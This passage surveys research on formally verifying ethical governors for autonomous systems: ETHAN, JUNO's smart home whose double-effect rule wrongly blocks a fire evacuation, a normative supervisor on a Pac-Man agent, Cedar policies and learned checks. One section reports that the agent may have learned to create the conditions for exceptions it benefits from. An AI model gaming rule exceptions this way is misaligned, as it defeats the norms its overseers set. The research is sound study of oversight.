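In one scenario the aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. If it turns left, it risks damaging itself (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). If it turns right, it risks damaging itself and hitting a member of the airport staff (rank 3). If it goes straight, it risks hitting an aircraft with people on board (rank 4). ETHAN turns left. In another scenario the agent detects an aircraft coming head-on and changes its phase from "cruise" to "emergency avoidance". In that phase two rules of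 the air rank below avoiding a collision, so the agent may break them to prevent one. The designers have in effect given both rules an exception without writing it into either.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that such an agent chooses the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. The group also checked individual scenarios. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, recall one in which an aircraft must make an emergency landing and has four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. Each site might or might not be available, which gives 16 combinations, and the checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

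Because the phases of flight exclude one another, the number of contexts grows only linearly with the number of phases. With eight phases and four concerns in each, the policy has 32 entries, and the checker has to consider eight contexts. Eight facts that could be true in any combination would produce 256 contexts. In most settings, contexts can overlap. A house, for example, can be dark, noisy and on fire at the same time. ETHAN also depends on the planner to label the plans correctly, and in the prototype the researchers wrote those labels by hand for each scenario.

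### JUNO

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues addressed overlapping contexts in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). They pointed out that ETHAN relies on an outside agent to supply a ranking for each context but does not specify how. Their system, JUNO, is built around an existing ethical reasoner, HERA, which can apply several moral theories to one model of a situation. The model lists the available actions, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the "mechanisms" that connect them, for example that people can see if it is day or the lights are on. It also gives consequences a numerical value and records whom they help or harm.

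JUNO adds context specifications to this. Each is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩, where the context guard φ is a logical formula that is true in that context and the update function f changes the values for that context. In Dennis and colleagues' example, an energy-saving program checks a home every ten minutes and turns off a light if the total value of the result would be above zero. Having the lights off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, when people need to see, and 0 at night, when they are asleep.

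| Context | Value of lights off | Would people be in the dark? | Value of that | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | No | – | 1 | Light off |
| Evening | 1 | Yes | −10 | −9 | Light stays on |
| Night | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | Light off |

In JUNO itself, an update function lists only the differences from a default model. If an update gives a new value for a consequence, JUNO uses that value; otherwise it keeps the default. An update can also add goals and background facts, but it cannot delete any. JUNO therefore returns to the default model at the start of each cycle and applies every update whose guard is true. If it updated the current model instead, the goal of letting a parent wrap Christmas presents would remain after Christmas.

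Several guards may be true at once, and their updates might then give the same consequence different values. JUNO prevents this with a consistency condition, which requires that if two contexts' guards can be true together, their updates agree on every value they both set. The order in which JUNO applies the updates therefore does not matter.

Checking pairs of contexts is enough, because any clash over a value is between two particular updates. Six contexts make only 15 pairs, although their guards could be true or false in up to 64 combinations. Somebody still has to work out whether two guards can be true together, which can be difficult for long formulas but should be easy for guards like "it is night and people are awake".

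Very little of this slows the running system because, as with the disclosure rule, the time needed to evaluate a guard is proportional to its length. The engine uses the closed-world assumption, so any fact missing from the agent's beliefs counts as false. This keeps evaluation simple, but if a smoke detector fails silently, the guard for "fire" is false and JUNO keeps using the values for an ordinary evening.

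### What JUNO's proofs cover

Dennis and colleagues proved general theorems about this machinery. The ethical reasoner receives a model that contains every value set by an active context and takes its remaining values from the default model. JUNO also never performs an action that the reasoner has judged impermissible, except for doing nothing, which is its fallback. These results hold for any set of contexts, so adding a context doesn't require proving them again.

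They cannot guarantee that a particular list of contexts leads to good behavior. To check this, the researchers used model checking on a case study of a smart home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. Its contexts are day, night with people awake, fire, a parent watching television, a parent wrapping presents, and noise or no noise from the children.

The home has two versions, each using a different moral theory. The utilitarian version adds up values and picks the action with the highest total. It does nothing on a normal day, turns on the lights in the evening, and turns on the console if the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version forbids using anyone merely as a means. Keeping the children quiet with a video game makes them a means to the parent's goal, which is acceptable only if the goal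 also benefits them. They benefit from the presents but not from the television, so this version turns on the console only when the parent wants to wrap presents. The Kantian principle can only rule actions out, so the utilitarian reasoner chooses among those that remain.

The property to be checked was the same for both versions:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)).

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B(fire) means that the agent believes there is a fire, and D(evacuate) means that it has tried to evacuate. The checker tried every combination of true and false guards at each step, rather than simulating a house, so it covered all possible sequences of contexts. These sequences can be infinite, but there are only finitely many states to visit. The proof succeeded automatically for both versions.

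The fire property is an invariant, meaning it must hold at every step, whatever rules are in force. Context guards seem to help most with properties like this. Parents who edit the values for screen time don't have to foresee how the new values will interact with fires, noise and darkness, because repeating the check covers all of those. If the property fails, the checker produces an example sequence that violates it. One line of specification replaces a long list of cases, but only for things that should be the same in every context. Whether the children should be allowed to play on a given evening depends on the context, so no invariant will settle whether the parents have set the values they really want.

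The fire property is also weaker than it may look. "Eventually" sets no deadline, an attempt to evacuate may fail, and the agent has to believe that there is a fire. Dennis and colleagues assumed that simple perception and logic would detect each context. They required contexts to be consistent and left resolving conflicts between them to future work. They reported no running times for the proofs, so it is hard to tell how many contexts a home could have before its check took as long as the one for three tasks.

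A partial answer is that the machinery for context can be small, and engineers can verify it once. But the proof that matters to the people in the house covers the machinery, values and contexts together, and engineers must repeat it after every edit.

### The house that would not evacuate

JUNO can also apply the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad consequences. Dennis and Fisher published an account in 2024 of what happened when the team tried it on the smart home. In their version an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

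1. The action itself does not have a negative value.
2. None of its intended consequences has a negative value.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive value.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences have a positive total value.

The simplified model in the paper has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe is worth 10. People can see if there is daylight or the lights are on. They leave if they can see and the house attempts an evacuation. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger.

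Suppose a fire breaks out at night. The sensible plan is to turn on the lights and evacuate, which has a total value of 10 − 1 = 9 and so meets the fifth condition. But the plan breaks the fourth condition, because the lights have a negative value and JUNO treats them as a means to safety. It counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, and without the lights nobody could see, so nobody would leave and reach safety.

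The other three options all fail the fifth condition. If the house attempts an evacuation in the dark, nobody gets out and the total is 0. If it only turns on the lights, the total is −1, and if it does neither, the total is 0. When JUNO finds no permissible action, it does nothing, so a false veto over one unit of electricity prevents the evacuation while the house burns.

Dennis and Fisher attribute the mistake to not having fully understood the fourth condition. Read literally, their simplified model also breaks the second and third. It lists the lights being on, which has a value of −1, as an intended consequence, and it gives no value to the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house. This may be a result of simplifying the example for print, but it is another sign that such a model is hard to check by eye.

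The example model has two actions, five consequences, four mechanisms and two values. Anyone could read it in a minute, and every line looks right. Lights cost a little, and safety is worth much more. Some researchers hope that people affected by a system can "sign off" on an explicit model of this kind, and that the system will then be correct by construction. The example is good evidence against relying on that, since the people who built the reasoner missed the fault themselves. The rule set was very short, as Saltzer and Schroeder would recommend, but the error came from how its rules combined with the engine's definition of a means.

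JUNO's consistency condition would not catch a fault like this either, because night and fire don't assign different values to the same thing. Each is harmless on its own, at least as far as the fourth condition goes, because by day people can see without the lights and on an ordinary night nobody needs to leave. A check that the house always evacuates in a fire would catch the fault, but only if someone thought to specify it.

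The JUNO team could not at first agree on how to fix the fault. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. It would then be a side effect that doesn't help anyone see, so it would no longer be a means to anyone's safety. The values are unchanged, and electricity use still counts as −1. The verdict depends on where in the causal chain someone put that −1, which a homeowner approving her values would not expect to have to decide.

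They conclude that an ethical reasoner needs validation as well as verification, and that engineers can do part of the validation by checking the reasoner's choices in specific scenarios. They suggest that a system that learns its users' preferences over time could rerun the standard scenarios during operation and raise an alarm when its new preferences conflict with ordinary ethics.

### Faster checks and fixed priorities

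More recent work has made some of these checks much faster. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), Ghosh and Smith modeled an uncrewed aircraft that has to taxi around obstacles and take off. They labeled its actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden depending on the situation. For instance, turning right at a certain distance is forbidden if obstacle 1 is there. Their algorithm removes every transition that involves a forbidden action, and a model checker then checks properties of the remaining model, for example whether the aircraft can eventually take off.

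That question took about 60 milliseconds with 3 obstacles and 74 with 40, and none of Ghosh and Smith's six questions took longer than 116. This is far less than three days for three tasks, but the two problems grow differently. Each new obstacle adds another stretch to the model, much as ETHAN's flight phases do, whereas each new independent fact doubles the number of combinations. Most of the questions also ask only whether some acceptable path exists. A governor requires a guarantee that no unacceptable path exists, and in this model that depends on people having labeled the forbidden actions correctly. Ghosh and Smith left uncertainty about the environment to future work, and their 2026 follow-up considers changes in the environment and more than one agent, according to Drechsler and Plump (2026) in *Formal Raising*.

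Drechsler and Plump try to do without contexts and exceptions. Their C program ranks principles in a table by priority, including protection of life (100), avoiding serious harm (90), truthfulness (50) and privacy (40). To compare two actions, it finds the highest priority at which their numbers of violations differ and selects the action with fewer. If the numbers are equal at every priority, it reports that it cannot choose between the actions using its principles. Some principles can also be strict, in which case the program rejects any action that violates a strict principle if an alternative violates no strict principles.

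This would handle the case of the grandson and the cake. Telling him about his grandmother's allergy violates privacy (40), but staying silent risks serious harm (90), so the robot speaks without anyone having to write an exception for nuts. The core comparison takes only about twenty lines of code, plus a few helper functions. But something must still tell the program that silence would cause serious harm, and Drechsler and Plump say their guarantee holds only if the description of the situation is right.

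The fixed order is also a problem because their table records harm only as present or absent. Any harm that the robot classifies as serious therefore outweighs any breach of privacy, no matter how unlikely the harm or how intimate the information. A visitor's cough could then justify disclosing a lot of private information. Drechsler and Plump concede that a single order is "potentially too rigid" and that priorities may have to vary with context. The program would then need an equivalent of JUNO's guards, and someone would have to recheck the table for every combination of guards.

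## Can a richer rule language hold the exceptions without enlarging the checker?

Adding an exception to the care home's formula changes the formula, and when a family edits a context in JUNO, somebody has to recheck the values and contexts together. People could instead use a language in which each exception is a separate line and the existing lines stay unchanged. One general rule engine would read all the lines and work out which prevail. Engineers would verify the engine once, and later additions would go into the rule set, which is only data.

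Logicians have a language of this kind, called defeasible deontic logic. It is deontic because it deals with obligations and permissions, and defeasible because a new fact can overturn a conclusion. It has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. If something is a sparrow, it is a bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless there is evidence against it. If something is a bird, it flies.
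- A defeater (⇝) blocks the conclusion of a defeasible rule but proves nothing itself. If a bird has a hurt wing, we can no longer conclude that it flies.

A superiority relation, written >, lists which rule wins when two rules conflict. In rules about conduct, the conclusion is what somebody ought to do, so "⇒ ¬disclose" means the robot ought not to disclose. An action is weakly permitted if the rules don't forbid it, and strongly permitted if a defeater makes an explicit exception to a prohibition.

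The care home's rule with one exception takes two lines:

- r: health ⇒ ¬disclose
- e: emergency ⇝ disclose

The engine derives a prohibition when the conditions of a rule for it are true and every opposing rule either does not apply or is outranked by a rule that does. On an ordinary day, r applies and e does not, so the robot may not disclose. When a resident falls, e also applies and nothing outranks it, so the prohibition no longer follows and the robot can answer the ambulance crew. If r were a strict rule, the exception would have no effect. To oblige the robot to answer, the home could replace e with a defeasible rule, "emergency ⇒ disclose", and rank it above r.

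The other four exceptions are defeaters as well: c for consent, t for treating clinicians, g for guardians and o for court orders. The resident's bar on her son needs one more prohibition and three priorities:

- b: health, barred ⇒ ¬disclose
- b > c, b > t, b > g

These seven rules and three priorities give the same verdicts as the home's formula in all 256 cases. Suppose the resident once consented to her son seeing her records but has since barred him. Rules r, b and c all apply, but b outranks c, so the robot stays silent. In an emergency e also applies, and since b does not outrank e, the robot may speak. The home added the bar without changing any of the six earlier rules, which is an advantage over rewriting a formula.

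The danger is that people will forget to rank the rules. If the home leaves out "b > c", an old consent form is enough to get the son his mother's records, and none of the lines looks wrong. Similarly, if one rule requires a disclosure, another forbids it and nobody has ranked them, the engine can derive neither conclusion. A governor that blocks only what the rules forbid will then allow the disclosure, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default.

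### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a governor around this logic, described in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They attached it to a program that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man by trial and error, with points as its reward. Pac-Man has to eat 97 food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and it can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers gave the program a "vegan" norm that forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts.

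Before each move, a translator turns the state of the game into facts (where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, and whether the ghosts are scared) and supplies the rules. The norm against eating ghosts is one line, "⇒ ¬eat", but the logic doesn't define eating. It needs further rules stating that a move north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and close enough. For example, if Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5), both could move to (2,4) at the same time. The ghost may well go elsewhere, but the rules are deliberately cautious and forbid Pac-Man from moving north.

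The theorem prover SPINdle derives these conclusions, and the supervisor removes the forbidden moves from the list of possible ones. The agent then picks the remaining move it expects to score best. Arkin's governor vetoed actions after they were proposed, whereas the supervisor narrows the choice beforehand, so the agent always has its best permitted action available.

Sometimes every move breaks a rule, for instance when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. JUNO's fallback of doing nothing doesn't help because a ghost may walk into Pac-Man. So for each move, the supervisor assumes that the move is obligatory and runs the prover again. The move's score is the number of rules that applied minus the number that this assumption defeated, and the program chooses among the moves with the highest score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, who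 held that when commands in the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the command that clashes with the fewest others.

This kind of count weights all rules equally, so a grave prohibition written as one line counts for less than a trivial one split into two. This hardly matters for ghosts, but a care home would have to be careful about how it divided its norms into lines.

### What happened in the games

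Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games with each of several rule sets. These are the results for a program that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | about 43 |
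| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | about 790, none of them blue |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid whole areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, but any ghost after a first violation | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
| Eat no ghosts, but more of the same color after a first violation | 90.6% | 1,216 | 68 |

The vegan norm prevented nearly all the ghost-eating and barely reduced the program's wins. The researchers proved that the rules can leave Pac-Man without a permitted move only when he is between two ghosts or in a dead end with one. An earlier run of 100 games with the same norm had produced no violations, so a short trial would have overstated how well the norm worked.

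In another short trial, the program had to spare only blue ghosts and still ate one, without breaking any of its rules. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's square together. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, but it was by the time they met. The researchers added a rule that kept Pac-Man away from such places, and the problem disappeared. The problem was also absent from a later run of 1,000 games without the extra rule, probably because the program had more training by then, so the trials don't show that the rule fixed it.

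The two rules about avoiding power pellets are crude and cause false vetoes. The trouble arose partly because the program had learned to play without the supervisor. The supervisor often deleted the program's top-ranked move, and the next-ranked move was sometimes to stand still, which the program might keep doing until a ghost caught it.

The last two rows of the table are the most direct test of the proposal because their rule sets contain exceptions. Each exception required one defeater per ghost color, such as "violated ⇝ eat", and no changes to the prover. But the translator had to change, because it had described only the current state of the game and now also had to record whether Pac-Man had already eaten a ghost.

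These exceptions may also have changed how the program played. It broke its norm 55 times with one exception and 57 times with the other, compared with about 43 times with the plain norm. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points that followed a first violation drew the program into places where a violation was unavoidable. A difference of about a dozen in 1,000 games could be chance, but their explanation is plausible. The effect would be a serious problem for any agent that keeps learning, because the agent may learn to bring about the conditions for an exception it benefits from.

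SPINdle was fast enough. The rule set for a given state rarely had more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average on a laptop, with a maximum of 97. When no move complied, scoring the alternatives took about 46 milliseconds. Reasoning time in SPINdle's logic grows only linearly with the size of the rule set, so a rule set ten times as long should take roughly ten times as long to apply.

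### Counting violations

The supervisor had a fault in the part that was supposed to stay fixed. Neufeld (2024) points out in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that it treated an action as a violation only if the prover could derive a prohibition of that specific action. So to stop an agent from jaywalking, the translator had to turn "jaywalking counts as breaking the law" into "if the agent ought not to break the law, it ought not to jaywalk".

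This trick fails for obligations that an agent can meet in more than one way. In Neufeld's example, a merchant in a game carries wood and ore through a forest where there are bandits. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack, it must negotiate. Handing over its goods counts as negotiating. Suppose singing does too. The translator would then produce one obligation to hand over the goods and another to sing. The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so each obligation forbids the other action, and the rules contradict each other even though the norms behind them do not.

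Neufeld's new test assumes that the agent takes a given action, then counts the statements that the prover can show to be obligatory but cannot show to be true. If the merchant sings, the prover can show that it has negotiated, so the test does not count the obligation to negotiate. The logic and the prover stayed the same, but Neufeld had to change how the translator writes the rules and how the supervisor reads the results. The earlier papers included a proof that the supervisor's filter returns only compliant actions, but the proof did not prevent this fault because it relied on the old notion of a violation.

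The count also helps when some violation is unavoidable. The merchant has to cross one dangerous area to leave home. Neufeld first trained it with a single fixed penalty for breaking the rules, and it fought the bandits, because fighting and handing over its goods carried the same penalty. With the count added, fighting involved two violations and handing over the goods only one, so the merchant handed them over. On a map with more dangerous areas, it entered one it could have avoided, because the other route would have taken it through two more.

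To save time, Neufeld also ran the prover in advance on every combination of the facts that the norms mention, and stored the counts in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut the time for 500 rounds of training from 733 milliseconds to about 3. A governor with such a table hardly needs an engine, because it only looks up a row. But the table doubles with every new fact, whereas the engine that evaluated the care home's formula didn't have to store the formula's cases.

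### Why not temporal logic?

Model checkers already accept rules over time written in linear temporal logic. Its symbol for "always", □, appeared in JUNO's fire property. If temporal logic could also express norms with exceptions, engineers could check those norms with their existing tools.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no formula of this logic can behave exactly like an obligation. Suppose a formula φ stood for an obligation, so that a run of the system satisfied φ if and only if it complied. Then ¬φ would stand for the absence of the obligation, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy ¬φ. A run that complied with the obligation would then satisfy both φ and ¬φ, which is impossible.

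A formula can still describe the runs that comply. For the home's rule with one exception, it would be

□(health ∧ ¬emergency → ¬disclose).

The exception is again part of the condition, so the formula must change whenever the home adds another exception. Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that produces such formulas from defeasible rules. It tries every combination of facts, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of facts, but it runs only once, before training.

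It still can't handle an obligation that arises only when the agent has broken another one. In the philosophical example, you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. A formula that requires full compliance makes the second duty pointless, because it allows no killing. A formula that treats the second duty as a substitute for the first permits gentle killing. The merchant's two formulas failed in these two ways. One kept the merchant at home forever, because the only way out led through danger. The other let it walk through both dangerous areas as long as it handed over its goods to the bandits. With the supervisor, it crossed only the dangerous area it couldn't avoid and handed over its goods there. Existing model checkers therefore don't accept the logic that suits exceptions best, and translating it into one they do accept brings back the exponential growth.

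### What a user has to trust

A care home that installed a normative supervisor would have to trust:

- the software that supplies the facts about the current situation;
- the translator, which turns those facts into logic and adds the rules for what counts as what;
- the theorem prover;
- the norms, including every exception;
- the priorities between rules, including those that nobody wrote;
- the method of choosing when every action breaks a rule.

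Only the prover stayed the same throughout the experiments. The translator seems the weakest point. Neufeld and colleagues call the translation of norms a "critical task", and even the ban on eating ghosts needed a few dozen lines about squares and directions. A norm about health information would need definitions of "disclose" and "emergency", which are much harder to specify than a position in a maze. The proposal therefore works as intended for the prover, but most of what people have to trust lies in other parts of the system.

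### Applying rules and proving things about them

SPINdle takes 1.1 milliseconds to apply the rules to one situation. The care home also wants to know whether the governor could ever send health information to a barred recipient outside an emergency or a court order, which is a question about every possible situation. Even when a language makes rules easy to apply, proving how they behave in every situation can be hard or impossible.

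| Rule language | Applying the rules to one case | Proving something about every case |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional rules, such as the home's formula | Time proportional to their length | Always possible, but may take exponential time |
| Propositional defeasible logic | Time proportional to their length | Always possible, but may take exponential time |
| Datalog | Always finishes | No general method for deciding whether two rule sets always agree |
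| First-order logic | May never finish if the engine has to search for a proof | No general method |
| Arbitrary code | May never finish | No general method for any interesting question about its behavior |

Propositional languages need a separate statement for every fact. If a home has 100 residents and 300 possible visitors, "this resident has barred this visitor" becomes 30,000 statements. Datalog, a language for querying databases, avoids this with variables that stand for any resident or visitor. Its rules can also refer to themselves, for example to define a guardian's deputies as including anyone to whom a deputy delegates. First-order logic adds unrestricted use of "every" and "some". Both make policies easier to write, but each loses some of the guarantees that propositional rules have. "No general method" means that no program can answer correctly for every rule set, though a program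 may still succeed with the rules a home uses.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies the last row of the table to whole agents. He treats an agent as a program that chooses each action from the history of its earlier actions and perceptions. A standard of behavior sorts histories into good and bad, and verifying the agent means checking that it always continues a good history with a good action. Jilk assumes that a good action is always available and that some histories are bad, so some programs meet the standard and others do not. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it meets the standard. Roughly, this is because someone could write an agent that behaves well until some other program finishes running, and then misbehaves. A procedure that could decide whether such agents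 meet the standard could also decide whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular agent is good, and the proof is easy for an agent that never acts. But a proof about a capable agent would have to cover everything it might learn, and engineers would have to redo it whenever they changed the code. Jilk therefore sees more promise in a separate "deontological governor", which he compares with Arkin's. If a program can decide whether an action follows the rules, such a governor should be fairly easy to build and to verify by hand, and the proof remains valid however the agent changes. This is a good argument for having an ethical governor, but it holds only for rules that a program can check, which limits how rich the rule language can be. For instance,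 a rule that lets an agent build only well-behaved successors would require the governor to decide whether any given successor is well-behaved, which Rice's theorem rules out. Jilk suggests requiring each successor to have the same governor, but he is unsure whether a program could always tell that the agent had installed it.

Jilk is also skeptical about what a proof of good intentions is worth. If a component's only output is "choose a good action", its developers can easily prove that it never outputs anything else, but whether the agent behaves well depends entirely on what the rest of the system does with that output. Jilk's paper is about certainty and about agents that can operate anywhere, and he accepts that these methods may be useful in narrow domains. A care home is a narrower domain than the whole world, but the example of the cake with nuts shows that it is broader than a maze.

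### A language restricted on purpose

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon Web Services uses to control access to data and services. The language limits what policies can express so that analysis is always possible. Each policy either permits or forbids a request, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Arkin's 2009 formula has the same form, with obligations in place of permits.

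The care home could write its rule as six Cedar policies. Five would permit a disclosure of health information, one for each exception. The sixth would forbid disclosure to a barred recipient unless there is an emergency or a court order. In Cedar, a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", and there are no priorities to change that, so an exception to a prohibition has to be written inside the prohibition, as in temporal logic. But mistakes in Cedar policies tend to be safer. If the home forgets an exception, Cedar refuses the disclosure, whereas a forgotten priority in defeasible logic could release the records.

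Cedar also has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes. A compiler can turn its policies into formulas for an automatic solver, which can then check claims about all possible requests. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a to-do list application has one policy that lets everyone create lists and look up their own, and another that forbids interns to create lists. If someone merges the two into a single policy that also stops interns from looking up their own lists, the solver detects the difference and produces an intern's request as a counterexample. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average across the applications Cutler and colleagues tested.

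Cedar arranges people into groups that can belong to other groups, and no group may end up inside itself. A policy can refer to only a limited number of people and groups, so Cedar's compiler gives the solver this condition for those alone. Stating it for every group could make the solver run out of time or return no answer. The limited version is enough for correct answers, and the questions remain decidable.

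Cutler and colleagues count Cedar's engine as part of what an application must trust. They modeled it in Lean, the proof language Agenra's core is written in, and proved that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit" and that Cedar refuses by default. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust. Even for an engine this simple, the team relies on testing rather than proof to check that the running code matches the model. It compares the two on large numbers of random inputs, and its random testing has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

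One exception to the safe defaults is that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Ignoring a "permit" is harmless, but if the policy about barred recipients failed because a record was incomplete, Cedar would not enforce the bar. Cedar's validator catches most such errors beforehand, if the home uses it.

Unlike the supervisor, Cedar only answers requests, so it can't express a duty to evacuate a burning house. It also can't choose the least bad option when every option is bad. The disclosure rule needs neither ability, and Cedar's solver could probably prove that rule's guarantee about barred recipients in a fraction of a second. The robot's own software would still have to include in each request whether there is an emergency.

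## What happens to verification when a check has to be learned?

The care home's engineers could try to define "emergency" by hand. They might start by counting any case where a fall sensor has gone off and the resident has not moved for thirty seconds. This definition misses a stroke in an armchair and wrongly includes a resident lying still on the floor at the end of a yoga class. The engineers can add conditions, but the qualification problem affects definitions as much as rules.

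"Consents" and "is distressed" are just as hard to check. A program can easily detect a signature, but not whether a nephew bullied his aunt into signing. Arkin and Shim's healthcare governor looks for cues such as raised voices, but a couple who are both hard of hearing may shout all day without being upset. Facial expressions are no more reliable in that setting. Dennis and Fisher explain that people with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a rule that looked for a frown would fail for them.

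People can recognize emergencies and distress much better than they can define them. Engineers therefore tend to collect examples, ask people to label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model's output then determines whether the predicate counts as true.

### One arbiter, many sources of evidence

No single method can supply all the evidence. The consequence engine simulated each action, which works well for predicting collisions. But Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can't establish whether an action threatens somebody's free will and is unlikely to predict how information will spread in a small group, such as a family and its health workers.

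Dennis and Fisher's 2018 architecture accepts this variety. The autonomous system sends its options to an ethical arbiter. Several evidential reasoners each assess the options for one ethical feature, such as safety, privacy or politeness, and put their findings into logical or numerical form. The arbiter reasons over these findings and returns its decision. Its program is declarative, meaning that it states what follows from what rather than listing steps. Such programs are easier to read and verify. Dennis and Fisher left open whether the evidence should include certainty or severity, and they acknowledged that the architecture does not by itself solve any of the problems they had listed.

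A learned model fits into this design as one more evidential reasoner, and engineers can still verify the arbiter separately. But their proof is conditional. Let p stand for the true values of all the predicates, p̂ for the values that the reasoners report, and f for the rules. Verification shows that the arbiter returns f(p̂) for every possible p̂. It follows that

if p̂ = p, then the verdict is f(p).

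If the predicates are right, the verdict is the one the rules require. Arkin's assumption of accurate target discrimination was a condition of this kind.

A wrong predicate doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. In an emergency, for instance, the robot may speak whatever the consent records contain. The verdict can be wrong only if at least one predicate is wrong, so if εᵢ is the probability that predicate i is wrong,

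P(wrong verdict) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

With eight predicates, each wrong 1% of the time, at most 8% of verdicts are wrong, no matter how the errors are related. This guarantee is weak, and it depends on error rates estimated in situations like those the robot will meet.

### The arithmetic of exceptions

The home's governor permits a disclosure of health information if any one of five exceptions holds (leaving aside the resident's bar on her son). Suppose a learned model checks each exception, and each check wrongly fires in 1% of forbidden cases, independently of the others. The governor blocks a forbidden disclosure only if all five checks are right, which happens with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. So it lets through

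1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of forbidden disclosures. With twenty exceptions, the figure is 18%. To keep it at 1%, each of five checks could misfire in only about 0.2% of forbidden cases, and each of twenty in only 0.05%. A new exception therefore tends to cause more false permits even if its wording is perfect and the engine applies it perfectly.

The checks' errors are probably not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. If one language model performs all five checks, a story that misleads it about an emergency may also mislead it about consent. The table shows how often forbidden disclosures get through under different assumptions, with each check's error rate fixed at 1%. The last column is for a home with a single exception that applies only if two checks agree.

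| When the checks misfire | Five exceptions, one check each | One exception, two checks that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same case | 5% | 0% |
| Independently | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| Only in a confusing tenth of cases | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Always in the same cases | 1% | 1% |

In the third row, each check misfires in 10% of the confusing cases, independently of the others, and never elsewhere.

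Correlated errors help a governor with many exceptions, because several mistakes fall on the same disclosure. But they make a second check less useful. Requiring two independent checks to agree is a hundred times safer than relying on one, and that gain disappears if both checks always fail together.

This is a problem for the plan to test each evidential reasoner separately. Two homes could measure the same 1% error rate for every check, yet one could leak five times as much as the other. It is better to test the whole governor as well. If it blocks all of 300 randomly chosen forbidden disclosures, the home can be about 95% confident that the governor lets through fewer than 1% of such disclosures, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This holds however the checks' errors are related, but the home must repeat the test whenever it adds an exception or replaces a model.

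These figures don't apply to someone who is trying to fool the governor. A governor with an average error rate of 1% may still be fooled nearly every time by one kind of story, and the nephew only has to find it once.

### Checks that can only add vetoes

A learned check carries a different risk if it can only block actions. Suppose the home adds a model that stops a disclosure when the resident seems distressed by the conversation. The governor now permits an action only if

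(the original rules permit it) ∧ ¬(the model detects distress).

This governor permits only what the original rules would also have permitted. Any proof that those rules never permit a certain kind of disclosure therefore still holds, however bad the model is, and the model is not in the trusted part for this guarantee. If the model misses the resident's distress, she is no worse off than she was without the model.

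Adding these checks causes more false vetoes. Five checks that each raise a false alarm in 1% of acceptable cases would block 4.9% of them if the errors were independent. In many cases that is only a nuisance, but the robot might also fail to warn a visitor about a nut allergy because his grandmother looked upset. A check that can only veto is therefore safe only where doing nothing is safe. The home may also be tempted to relax a strict rule because the model seems to cover the same cases, but it would then be relying on the model after all.

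### Learning the rule

Machine learning can also produce the rules themselves. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives ethical principles from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. In the main example, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. An ethicist scores both options on five duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

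In one case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane on a clear road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so GenEth subtracts the second set of scores from the first and stores the case as +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy. It also stores the reverse, −2 and +2, as an example of a wrong preference.

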